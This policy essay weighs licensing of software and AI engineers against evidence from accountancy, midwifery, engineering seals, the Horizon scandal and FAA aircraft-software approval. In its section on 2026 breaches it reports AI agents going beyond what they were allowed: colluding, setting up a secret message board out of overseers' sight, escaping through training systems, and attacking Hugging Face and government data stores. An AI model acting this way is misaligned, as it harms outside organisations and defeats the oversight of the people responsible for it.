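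Programming is much closer to the second group, so the trend suggests that a general licence for programmers would do even worse than the average. But individual occupations varied widely around the trend. States probably leave waiters unlicensed because a bad waiter does little harm, but that is unlikely to be why they don't license people who write software for pacemakers. Programming is also a much newer occupation, and most of it already falls under the industrial exemption.

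### A fifth year of study for accountants

Accounting provides a better test of one barrier, the amount of college credit required, because states raised it at different times. CPAs once needed 120 hours of credit, or about four years of study. In the 1980s their main professional body, the AICPA, began pressing states to require 150. According to Chicago Booth, a business school, the AICPA argued that new laws required accountants to know more, and that extra education would make them more competent and ethical, improve audits and raise wages.

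Vereckey writes in *‘150-hour rule’ for CPA certification causes a 26% drop in minority entrants* that every state had adopted the rule by 2015. But most states did not specify what the extra courses should cover, so a future auditor could spend the fifth year studying literature.

*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) compared accountants who qualified before and after their states adopted the 150-hour rule. The rule reduced the number of strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under it did no better on labour-market measures of quality. They wrote about as well as other CPAs and left public accounting at similar rates.

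*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2024) compared entry by race, using state records to count new CPAs and names to estimate each person's race. After a state adopted the rule, the number of new Black and Hispanic CPAs fell by 26 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for white and Asian CPAs. The paper also compared the two groups within the same state and year to rule out other changes in a state's economy, and entry still fell 13 per cent more for Black and Hispanic candidates.

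Money seems to be the main reason. The declines were concentrated in states that gave students the least financial aid, and after the rule, new CPAs in both groups increasingly came from universities whose students had well-off parents. A fifth year costs a student tuition and a year's salary, and a student whose parents can't help may not be able to borrow enough to cover both.

Sutherland and colleagues also looked for better accounting and found none:

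- Fewer candidates passed the CPA examination at the first attempt, and more passed after retaking it.
- State boards disciplined accountants from before and after the rule at similar rates, for both minor and serious offences.
- Employers' job advertisements did not show a greater preference for candidates with the extra year.

None of these is a direct measure of audit quality. Boards discipline only about 0.5 per cent of CPAs during their careers, so a small improvement in conduct would be hard to detect. But the AICPA had promised better competence and ethics, and two studies using different measures found no sign of either.

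Supporters of the rule think it gets too much of the blame for the shortage of accountants. Cowan, Filzen and Hyatt (2025), in *Graduate Accounting Education After CPA Licensure Reform*, list other causes, including low starting salaries, long hours, a dull image and a difficult examination. They consider the rule's effect marginal by comparison and call reform shortsighted. They add that accountancy is the only learned profession cutting the education it requires. The AICPA used to argue that graduate study had not kept people out of other professions, and that it would attract ambitious minority students to accounting.

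The studies compared states before and after they adopted the rule, so low pay or a dull image would not explain the results unless they happened to get worse at the same time. Cowan and colleagues may well be right about the other causes too, since accounting could be unpopular for several reasons. The AICPA's prediction about minority students was wrong.

Another defence is that the extra year tests character even if it teaches little accounting. Alexa Keating, who graduated in 2026 with 150 hours, told CFO Dive that the rule was "almost like a test of will". Economists take this idea seriously because even a useless course can show employers who is determined enough to finish it. Sutherland and colleagues found some support for it: CPAs who qualified under the rule stayed in the profession longer, and the increase was five months greater for Black and Hispanic CPAs. But they considered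 this effect small compared with the fall in entry. The extra year also partly tests wealth, because it costs students a year's salary.

Extra study can even leave accountants worse off if it is too specialised. Chicago Booth describes research by Anthony Le and Parth Shah, who found that accountants in states requiring more credits in accounting itself earned less and were less likely to move to jobs outside accounting. Le and Shah think employers could pay them less because their skills were harder to use elsewhere.

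The profession has since changed its position. In 2024 the head of KPMG's American business said that the cost of becoming a CPA had "become too high" (Zank, 2025). In May 2025 the AICPA and the association of state boards approved another route, requiring a bachelor's degree in accounting, two years of experience and the examination. By July 2026 all but five states (Michigan, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Wyoming and Florida) had made a similar change, CFO Dive reported. In August the mayor of Washington, D.C., signed a bill to do the same, subject to review by Congress (Hagy, 2026).

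The reforms suggest that anyone designing a software licence should be wary of requiring more years of general education. They are not evidence that accountants could do without a licence, because they kept the examination and added a year of supervised work.

### Where licensing worked

The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from midwifery. In the early twentieth century, childbirth killed roughly one American mother in 150. Midwives attended many births, and most states let anyone practise. Between 1900 and 1940, states and some cities began to require midwives to have a licence.

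Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees studied midwife licensing laws in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The laws took effect at different times, so the economists could compare death rates in places that had just started licensing midwives with rates in places that had not. They found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 per cent. At 700 deaths per 100,000 births, that would be about 50 fewer deaths. The main reason for caution is that places that licensed midwives may also have been improving their hospitals or water supply, though the economists tried to allow for such differences.

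Midwife licensing had several advantages over the accountants' fifth-year requirement. It set a minimum standard where there had often been none, whereas accountants already had to pass a difficult examination. Infection caused many of the deaths, and a midwife could quickly learn to wash her hands and recognise when to call a doctor. A mother could not easily check whether a midwife knew these things, and a bad choice could be fatal.

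Developers can learn fairly quickly to avoid some programming mistakes, such as storing passwords in plain text or letting a stranger's input run as a command, but customers rarely find out whether they have. A short compulsory test on such mistakes would be much cheaper than a degree and might prevent a good deal of harm, though it would do little about the subtler design errors that experienced engineers make.

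Licensing doesn't always shrink an occupation. *The Labor‐Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing* reports that licensing raised American nurses' wages by 5 to 10 per cent, and finds no evidence that it reduced the number of people in nursing. Wages rose faster for minority nurses than for others. A licence may help people whom employers would otherwise underestimate, because it shows they can do the job.

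Licences seem to matter less where customers have other ways to judge quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson, 2020) studied an online platform for hiring plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. The platform added a label to a worker's profile once it had checked their licence. Customers' choices differed little between just before and just after the label appeared, but customers responded strongly to prices and reviews. In a separate survey, only about 1 per cent of people who had hired someone for home improvements named a licence among their main reasons for choosing that person.

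In a comparison of states with strict and lenient licensing rules, customers in the stricter states had fewer workers competing for their job and paid higher prices, but they gave no better reviews and were no more likely to use the platform they had hired through again.

However, reviews can only reflect what customers notice. A homeowner can see that the new sockets work but not that the wiring behind them may start a fire in ten years. People who review a banking app can say whether it is slow or confusing, but few could say whether it protects their account details. The platform study is therefore good evidence against licensing people who build websites for bakeries, but weaker evidence against licensing people who build software that could have hidden dangers.

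### Who would be shut out of software work

A licence that required a computing degree would exclude a large share of working programmers. In a 2020 survey by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, about three-quarters of professional developers had at least a bachelor's degree. Of those who had studied at university, about six in ten had specialised in computing. These figures suggest that around half of professional developers had no computing degree. The respondents were volunteers, so the true share could differ somewhat.

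Even if a legislature exempted programmers who already had jobs, people with similar backgrounds would find it harder to enter the field later. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, so one who stopped work for a year to qualify would lose roughly that much in wages, plus tuition. A licence that required only an examination might take just a few months of evening study. The accountants' experience suggests that people from poorer families would be the most likely to give up if the licence required another year at university.

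Licensing would also affect volunteers. Much of the world's software is *open source*, meaning that anyone may read, use and change the code, and many contributors work on it unpaid. Black Duck, a security company, examined 965 commercial programs in 2024 and found open-source code in 97 per cent of them. Few volunteers would pay for a licence to give their work away, so a law that covered them would deprive companies of some of the free code they depend on. Exempting them would mean that unlicensed people still wrote much of the code in critical systems.

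An attack discovered in March 2024 supports arguments both for and against licensing. Someone using the name Jia Tan helped maintain XZ Utils, a small open-source tool for compressing data, for more than two years, then hid a way to break into computers that used it. Nobody knows who Jia Tan is, and a licence would at least have required a real identity. But Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who was not responsible for the tool, caught the attack by chance after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. He could trace the cause because anyone could read the code, and a closed group of licensed contributors might have had fewer people like him.

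Because software work moves abroad so easily, licensing only the engineers who work in a country would have limited effects. Imports would hold down both prices and any improvement in quality. Local beginners would have to pay for a licence and then compete with foreigners who had not. If the law also covered foreigners whose software was sold in the country, it would shut out many skilled people who had no practical way to qualify.

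Licensing can also be an obstacle for engineers who move to a new country. Until 2023, Ontario's engineering regulator required applicants to have at least a year of Canadian experience, no matter how much experience they had elsewhere. Newcomers often struggled to get that experience without a licence.

### When someone else bears the harm

Software can harm people who did not buy it, and a comparison of what customers pay with what they get leaves those people out. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The passengers and patients had not chosen CrowdStrike, and most had probably never heard of it.

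Benefits to third parties can change the result of the repair example. Customers paid $10 more for work they valued at $8 more, so they lost $2. If better repairs also saved the neighbours $5 in damage, licensing would produce a net gain of $3. Customers would still be $2 worse off, so few would hire a licensed repairer unless the law made them.

Friedman preferred certification to licensing. A certificate tells buyers who is competent, which is enough if only they are at risk, but it gives them no reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Friedman's own example of harm to strangers, a doctor who starts an epidemic, fits dangerous software better than it fits most of the occupations economists have studied.

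Kleiner and Soltas left harm to outsiders out of their estimate, but calculated how large the benefit to outsiders would have to be to reverse it. People other than the customer would have to gain about 8.6 per cent of the price of the service from each year of required training. Customers themselves would pay only about 6 per cent more. They thought such a large benefit to outsiders implausible in the occupations they studied, including those where a bad worker mainly harms the customer. It seems plausible for the software in a car's brakes, whose failure can kill pedestrians, but not for a photo-editing app.

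Harm to outsiders is a reason for the law to intervene, but not necessarily through licensing. CrowdStrike traced the crash to gaps in its testing and promised to release future updates in stages. There is no obvious reason to think its engineers would have failed a licensing exam.

### Keeping a licensing board from serving its members

Leland warned that a profession that controls its own minimum standard would probably set it too high, because its members earn more when there are fewer of them. Economists use the term *capture* for a regulator serving the people it regulates instead of the public.

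Engineering licensing can also restrict what unlicensed people say. In Oregon, Mats Järlström studied the timing of yellow traffic lights after his wife got a ticket from a red-light camera. He had a degree in electronics engineering but no state licence. When he sent his criticisms to officials and described himself as an engineer, the state's engineering board fined him $500. A federal court ruled in 2018 that he could continue to discuss traffic lights and call himself an engineer.

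Sharma accepts that a board of AI engineers might put its members first. As safeguards, she proposes appointing people from outside the profession, having outsiders help enforce the rules, and making the board obey competition law. Other professions have tried all of these, with mixed results.

Half the members of the General Medical Council's governing council are not doctors, but American licensing boards mostly leave practitioners in charge. The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth examined 1,790 of them for a 2017 article and found that the law gave practitioners a majority on 85 per cent. On North Carolina's dental board, six dentists and a dental hygienist outnumbered the one member who represented consumers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, after dentists complained about these competitors' low prices. A lay majority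 on a software board could outvote the engineers, though its members would still need engineers to explain the choices on technical questions.

Outside enforcement has a better record in auditing. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act took oversight of listed companies' auditors away from the profession and gave it to the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants. DeFond and Lennox found in a 2011 study that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Act, and that on average they had done worse work than those that stayed. But outside bodies can also get too close to the people they inspect. KPMG hired staff from the board and used leaked information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for using that information and for cheating on internal training tests.

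In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the North Carolina dentists, holding that a board controlled by active practitioners can break competition law unless the state actively supervises it. Later that year Teladoc, a company that offers medical consultations by telephone and video, used the ruling to challenge a Texas Medical Board rule that would have required doctors to see patients in person before prescribing for them remotely. A judge blocked the rule, and in 2017 Texas changed its law to allow more remote treatment.

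These cases concerned boards that restricted competition on their own authority. If a legislature writes the restriction into law, competition law generally does not apply, and practitioners are free to lobby for such laws. Sharma's safeguards would therefore have done little to stop the 150-hour rule, which the AICPA openly asked states to adopt. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring an independent review of the entry requirements every few years, including how many people they exclude and whether the work has improved.

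## Licensing only engineers who sign off critical systems or build AI

A licence for every programmer would mostly burden people whose mistakes do little harm. Of three narrower schemes, one would license only engineers who approve dangerous systems. Another, already used in Britain, is a voluntary chartered title for computing professionals. Sharma's scheme would license people who build commercial AI. The schemes also differ in what work they would cover, who would enforce them, and what harm they would miss.

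### One name for a team's work

Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, compares software developers with structural engineers, who stamp the plans they approve and are personally responsible if a design fault brings the building down. A developer can release code that kills hundreds of people without facing comparable personal responsibility. California began licensing civil engineers only after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928, killing around 400 people.

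The stamp, or seal, makes one person responsible for the work of many people. Its limits became clear on 17 July 1981, when two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways, one above the other, from the same steel rods. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, the steel company proposed twelve rods instead of six, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one.

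The change roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. It was as if two people were hanging from a rope, one above the other, and the lower one let go of the rope and grabbed the other's legs. The rope would carry the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands would have to hold twice as much. NIST (2011) reports that government investigators concluded that the connections were too weak and that the collapse probably began at one of them.

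Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, had approved the change without doing the work needed to confirm it was safe. Jack Gillum, who headed the engineering firm, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Neither man reviewed the steel company's detailed drawings. A technician checked the sizes and materials, but the firm's policy called for a closer review of connections with no backup. *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* adds that the steel company and the engineers disputed what they had told each other about the change.

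Sharma writes that the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected the argument that each engineer was responsible only for their own part of the work, and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri's licensing board took away both men's licences, and an appeals court upheld its decision in 1988.

It is less clear whether a seal also makes an engineer liable for damages. People suing engineers often cite the Missouri case to argue that it does, but *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability* describes this as a theory litigants have tried, separate from the usual standard of care.

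The Hyatt Regency walkways fell even though Gillum, a licensed engineer, had sealed the drawings. His seal made it much harder for him to blame somebody else. That accountability may also make other engineers check more carefully, though one disaster can't show how often that happens.

Auditors offer a slightly different model. In Britain, the individual in charge of an audit signs the report in their own name on behalf of the audit firm, after a team has checked samples of the company's records. The auditor's opinion gives only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no error big enough to mislead investors, and it covers one set of accounts, usually for one year. The auditor also comes from outside the company, whereas a structural engineer usually seals work that their own firm has done.

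*A Plan for Professionalism* (Howard, 2024) proposes applying the structural engineer's model to software, much as the NCEES guide does. On each project that needed one, an "Engineer of Record" would sign off every piece of work, and only that engineer would have to be certified.

A state could decide which projects need a signature by using tests like Laplante's, such as whether a fault could directly injure someone. A licensing board could discipline engineers who signed carelessly, but somebody would also have to stop companies from releasing unsigned software. Local permit offices do this for buildings by refusing plans without a seal. Most software is sold without passing through such an office, so the law would have to give the job to a product regulator or to buyers such as hospitals.

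### Where the 5 to 10 per cent comes from

*You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)* (2022), Black Marble's update of a 2004 student essay, reports Steve McConnell's estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of software engineers would need a licence, specifically those who work on safety-critical systems. That estimate suits this kind of scheme. The essay cites pages 103 and 104 of McConnell's book *After the Gold Rush* (1999).

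The essay links the estimate to the share of American engineering graduates who had licences in 1996, which it also takes from the book:

| Branch | Licensed |
|---|---|
| Civil | 44% |
| Mechanical | 23% |
| Electrical | 9% |
| Chemical | 8% |
| All engineering | 18% |

If McConnell did base the estimate on these figures, it is an analogy with branches such as electrical and chemical engineering rather than a count of dangerous software jobs. The analogy is flawed because the industrial exemption keeps the figure for electrical engineers low, even though many exempt engineers design dangerous products. A law requiring a signature on all safety-critical software could need more licensed engineers than the estimate, or fewer if each one approved the work of a large team.

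The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024. Licensing 5 to 10 per cent of them would mean issuing roughly 85,000 to 170,000 licences, far more than the number of people who took the national software examination.

McConnell supported licensing as one part of a larger change. In *Professional Software Engineering* (1999), he and Tripp listed it alongside accredited degrees, supervised experience, continuing education and a code of ethics. They called the moves then under way towards a profession "both positive and necessary", but acknowledged that reactions to licensing ranged from "Of course!" to "Hell, no!"

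### Signing off a program that keeps changing

Pete McBreen argued in *Software Craftsmanship* that no single engineer could sign off a complete piece of software. According to Black Marble, he thought projects were too large and complex, and that software, unlike buildings, had no agreed legal standard to check against. He preferred a system in which senior programmers train apprentices for years and take personal responsibility for their programs.

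McBreen's objection about size is the weaker one. An engineer who seals a hotel's plans has not checked every bolt either, but is responsible for making sure competent people check the parts that matter. Gillum's firm had a policy for this but didn't follow it. A lead software engineer could likewise be responsible for making sure the team reviews and tests the dangerous parts of a program.

The lack of a standard is more serious, because engineers who sign off a system need to know what they are certifying. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a walkway and compare it with the building code. Some industries, such as medical devices, have software standards, but these mostly cover how a company should develop and test its software. An engineer could confirm that the team had followed one and still not know whether the program was safe.

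Software also changes much more often than a building does. Suppose a team makes 40 changes a week to a hospital's prescribing system, and carefully checking each change takes two hours. One engineer would need 80 hours a week to approve them all. If AI agents allowed the team to make 400 changes a week, the checks would take 800 hours, the full-time work of 20 engineers.

The engineer could personally approve only the risky changes and let the rest through after automatic tests. That would save a lot of time, but the risky changes aren't always obvious. The change to the rods at the Hyatt Regency seemed minor. The faulty CrowdStrike update was a small data file of a kind the company sent out routinely.

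England's National Health Service has used a more practical version. Under its safety standard for health software, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician such as a doctor or nurse. The officer approves a written case that the software is safe enough to use, and the manufacturer must revisit that case when it changes the software. The officer vouches that the manufacturer has looked for ways the software could harm patients and dealt with them adequately, not that every line of code is correct. A good list of dangers for the dosing program that accepted pounds as kilograms would have included entering a weight in the wrong units.

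This is close to an auditor's opinion and seems the most realistic form of sign-off for software that keeps changing. But the officer's signature is less reassuring than an auditor's. An auditor can usually ignore small errors because they have little effect on the totals, whereas one wrong character in a program can cause a fatal overdose.

Such a scheme would also miss software that nobody had classed as dangerous. In the 1990s, few people would have listed an accounting system for post offices as safety-critical.

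### Britain's chartered title

Faults in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, made it look as though money was missing from branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, often relying on Horizon's figures. Some went to prison and many lost their savings. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the apparent losses, and in 2024 Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions.

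BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, responded by calling for professional registration. BCS was founded in 1957 as the British Computer Society and has had a royal charter since 1984. Experienced members can apply to become Chartered IT Professionals, and BCS keeps a register of those who succeed. It can also put qualified members forward for the older title of Chartered Engineer. Members agree to follow a code of conduct, and BCS can expel those who break it.

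Nobody needs the title to write software, and no type of work requires it unless an employer or client asks for it. BCS can take the title away, but the person can carry on working. BCS has about 70,000 members, including students and people abroad, while Britain has nearly 2 million IT specialists. Even if every member worked in Britain, they would make up less than 4 per cent of those specialists, and many members are not chartered.

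According to Black Marble, BCS created the Chartered IT Professional title when it reorganised its membership in the early 2000s. BCS reported a 200 per cent rise in membership applications after introducing the new grades, but had no plans at the time for a compulsory licence. Looking back in 2022, the essay's author saw "no clamour for licensing" and thought little had changed.

In 2024, after the Horizon scandal, BCS argued that everyone in a high-stakes technology role, especially in AI, should be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence, ethics and accountability. If employers or the government required registration, it would work much like a licence for those jobs, even without a law reserving them for registered professionals.

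Part of the Horizon scandal supports BCS's case for registration. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that an engineer at Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, had given evidence in Post Office prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about. The engineer later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. Registration could have included training in those duties. It could also have given other engineers somewhere outside Fujitsu to report concerns, and a reason to do so.

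But licensed professionals were already involved. The solicitors and barristers who handled the prosecutions had duties to the court that came before the Post Office's interests, yet the prosecutions continued for well over a decade. Post Office executives also kept defending Horizon publicly, and registering engineers would not have given BCS any power over those executives. Registration might have exposed the bugs sooner, but Horizon is weak evidence that it would have been enough to stop the prosecutions.

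BCS made a related appeal in September 2026. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech in Edinburgh in which BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI developers with doctors, lawyers, architects and engineers. She said those professions acquired qualifications and oversight because society learned, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them. In a BCS survey, four out of five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification for AI. BCS members chose to join a professional body, so other programmers may be less keen.

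Logan was especially interested in AI assurance, the job of checking whether AI systems are safe and do what their suppliers claim. BCS leads a government-backed group that is trying to lay the foundations of a profession in this field. Its practitioners would be more like auditors than programmers. A chartered title could work better for them than for programmers in general, provided that buyers insisted on a check by someone who had it. The law could create that demand, as it does for company audits.

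### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Sharma would make the licence compulsory. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, her 2023 version of the proposal, she left open whether Congress or the states should create the licence, and described a licensing body made up of AI engineers. In her 2025 article she prefers a single federal board, because AI crosses state borders easily, and wants it to include members of the public as well as engineers.

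People would need the licence to build AI products for commercial use. Academic research and contributions to open-source projects would be exempt, much as a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The board would settle details such as whether somebody who only collects training data or tests a finished model is practising AI engineering. Sharma would rather not fix the definition in law, so that the board could later create different grades of licence or open some tasks to unlicensed people, much as nurse practitioners now do some work that once only doctors could do.

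Entrants would need standardised training and would have to prove their competence. Sharma notes that few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and she wants these courses to be mandatory.

The board and professional associations would then write detailed standards. Sharma's model for these is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which American psychiatrists use to diagnose patients. For one edition, thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft criteria and answering public comments. She considers existing AI standards, including the ACM code and the work of the government's standards institute, "threadbare" by comparison.

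Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards, for instance by failing to check training data for bias or private information. A tribunal could fine the engineer, require more training, restrict their work, or suspend or revoke the licence. Sharma suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, partly so that engineers would not judge their friends. She also wants the government to fund the board properly, because state medical boards often lack the staff to investigate doctors.

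Sharma also proposes using the seal. Whoever gave final approval to an AI product would be responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

*Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) had suggested a smaller version based entirely on that approval. A regulated "AI Architect" would certify a product much as a chartered civil engineer does, and a company would need the certificate to put a "Trustworthy AI" stamp on it. An architect who certified a bad product could face disciplinary action or a lawsuit. But companies that didn't want the stamp would not need an architect, so the scheme would probably miss the most careless ones.

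### Objections to an AI licence

Hadley (2022) compared nine policies in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* and considered licensing AI developers unpromising. Licensing had already failed to attract software engineers in Texas and nationally, and Hadley saw little reason to expect a better result for AI. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) expressed "mixed feelings" about Sharma's article. He saw the appeal of licensing software engineers but had never thought it feasible.

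The history offers less evidence about a compulsory licence like Sharma's, but it suggests that one would be hard to pass. Doctors and accountants lobbied for their licences, whereas few engineers have asked for one, and companies that depend on engineers would probably resist.

Critics also say that AI has no settled standards to enforce. Sharma, who would start with simple rules, points out that some people build AI models without understanding basic statistics, and that a standard could address this now. Her argument works well for basic competence, but less well for the detailed manual she wants. Experts who started a six-year manual in 2020 would have planned it before ChatGPT existed and published it in 2026. The board would have to publish short, provisional rules and revise them often, which would leave less time for the field tests and public comments that she admires in psychiatry.

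Deciding who would need a licence is harder. Many ordinary programs now include AI, often because a developer has connected them to another company's model. A student who adds a ready-made chatbot to a bakery's website might count as having built a commercial AI product. The board could exempt such cases, but then it might also exempt a developer who connects the same model to a hospital's prescribing system. Hadley cites Mittelstadt's narrower idea of targeting licences at developers of riskier or public-sector tools, such as facial recognition for the police. This would exempt the student's chatbot, but the board would still have to keep a list of risky uses.

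The exemption for open-source work creates another gap. Unlicensed volunteers could train and publish a model, which a company could then put in a product. The company's licensed engineer would have to answer for a model other people made. Structural engineers also rely on materials they did not make, but they can get test results for a batch of steel and calculate how much load it will hold. No test gives an engineer similar confidence in how a model will behave in every situation.

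Finally, companies make many of the decisions that cause harm. Hadley argues that AI failures can rarely be traced to one person or action, and that individual developers have little influence over their employers. Sharma answers that boards and executives lack the expertise to know what is feasible or safe, so they have to rely on engineers' judgement.

A seal would remove the need to trace a failure to one of many contributors, because the engineer who signed would be responsible. But that engineer might not have enough control. Gillum headed the firm whose staff skipped the proper check, so he could have made sure they did it. An employee at a large AI company may have to approve a model without the power to delay its release or hire more testers. For the seal to be fair, the law would have to give the signing engineer the power to stop a release, and protect their job if they used it.

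### Whether a licence would have stopped the 2026 breaches

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. O'Sullivan reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents began communicating with one another, exploited weaknesses in the company's training systems and set up a secret message board. About 700 of them then jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agents had also broken into an Australian government store of health data in June. OpenAI said it discovered this only in August, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about how long the company took to tell his government. Gosier adds that OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to break into the US Education Department's website to collect data from its civil rights office.

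Logan cited the Hugging Face attack in her speech. Sharma told Gosier that she "did not really expect it to be this soon" and renewed her call for a licensed profession. She said this was "not a quick fix", because engineers first need chances to meet, share information and develop common standards.

An entry examination would probably not have prevented the breaches, since OpenAI can hire some of the world's most skilled AI engineers. The right to refuse a reckless order would have helped little unless somebody had recognised the danger. According to Gosier, the people overseeing agents in such cases did not approve the break-ins and sometimes did not know about them at the time.

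Sharma's licence might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The agents got out through systems that OpenAI used for training, and her plan exempts research that does not produce something for the public, so OpenAI could have argued that its agents were still part of an experiment. The board could have replied that a company training models to sell is doing commercial work from the start, but Sharma's comparison with laboratory medicine leaves that open to dispute. It would be safer to require a licence to run any powerful agents that might reach outside systems, whether or not the company plans to sell them.

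A practice standard and a signature could have done more. Duncan could have calculated the load on the hotel's walkways, but nobody can calculate everything that 1,200 agents might do. An engineer can still check things like whether the agents can reach the internet, which passwords they have, and whether someone will get a warning if they behave strangely. A named engineer who had to approve those safeguards before the agents started would have had a strong reason to look for weaknesses. They might still have missed the ones the agents found, since attackers regularly find flaws that competent security engineers overlook.

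A licence would have had a better chance of improving what happened after the breach. Engineers with a professional duty to report serious incidents might have warned Australia as soon as they learned of it, and a tribunal could have investigated without relying on OpenAI's own account. But neither could have happened before August, because OpenAI says it did not know about the breach until then. Its engineers might have noticed sooner with better monitoring, though the company usually decides how much monitoring to pay for.

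## Regulating the product or the company instead of the engineer

Since companies decide how much testing and monitoring to pay for, some people would rather regulate the company, or the software it sells, than the engineers who work there. The law already regulates toasters this way. The person who designs a toaster doesn't need a licence, but the toaster has to meet safety standards, and if it injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay.

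Regulators can inspect software much as they inspect other mass-produced goods. A company may sell the same program to a million customers, and an inspector who tests one copy has in effect tested them all. A doctor treats one patient at a time, and nobody can inspect the treatment beforehand, so the state checks the doctor. Large teams write most big programs, and Mittelstadt points out that often no single person fully understands the result. He thinks codes of professional ethics focus the debate on unethical individuals rather than on companies whose business does harm, though he would also license developers of high-risk AI.

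The comparison works less well for a program written for one client. It also works less well for software that changes every week, because an inspector who approves one version can't vouch for the next.

Knight and Leveson ended *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* with a list of alternatives to licensing, including government oversight, pressure from insurers, and independent inspection of software and the products that contain it. They thought each industry should choose its own combination. Aviation's combination is one of the most thorough.

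### How the FAA approves aircraft software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, approves software as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. Manufacturers usually follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts as one way of complying with its safety rules. A typical project goes through these stages:

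1. The manufacturer works out how bad each possible failure would be, which determines the software's level. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash, and level D is for software whose failure would be a minor problem.
2. The manufacturer plans how to meet the standard's objectives for that level. There are 71 at level A and 26 at level D. For 30 of the level A objectives, the person who checks the work must be someone other than its author.
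3. Engineers write the requirements, design, code and tests. They keep records linking each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it.
4. FAA engineers, or people acting for the FAA, review samples of this evidence. They might follow one requirement all the way to its test results. They look harder at unusual designs and inexperienced manufacturers.
5. Before official tests, inspectors check that the equipment contains exactly the version of the software that the reviewers accepted.
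6. The FAA approves the software with the rest of the design. If the manufacturer changes the software later, it must analyse what the change could affect and test those parts again.

Requiring manufacturers to provide evidence that they met set objectives gives reviewers something definite to check, which most software lacks. But the evidence mainly shows that the software meets its requirements, so a manufacturer can meet every objective and still build something dangerous if the requirements are wrong.

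The system also depends on individual engineers. The FAA has too few staff engineers to review everything itself, so it appoints private engineers, called designated engineering representatives. Some are consultants, and others work for the manufacturer whose software they review. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), a representative with the right authority can approve software for official testing by signing a statement of compliance. The representative doesn't need a state engineering licence, but the FAA limits what each one may approve and can end the appointment.

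A large manufacturer can get an authorisation for the whole company instead, and then choose employees to act for the FAA. Boeing has had one since 2009.

### What the 737 MAX shows about product approval

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018, a false reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

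The software met Boeing's requirements, and the worst mistakes came earlier. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and react within seconds, so it did not treat such a failure as potentially catastrophic. During development, Boeing also let MCAS move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned, without making the change clear to everyone at the FAA who needed to know.

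A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey of employees with this authority, 39 per cent of those who replied reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

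The FAA's approval could be no more reliable than the information it got from Boeing's staff, whose careers depended on Boeing. This is strong evidence against the claim that product approval is enough.

But a product regulator can take a product out of use, which a licensing board cannot do. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. Regulators could have acted sooner. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying.

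### What Enron shows about licensed professionals

The Boeing employees might have spoken up if they had belonged to a licensed profession with a duty to the public, but Enron's auditors belonged to one and still approved the company's misleading accounts.

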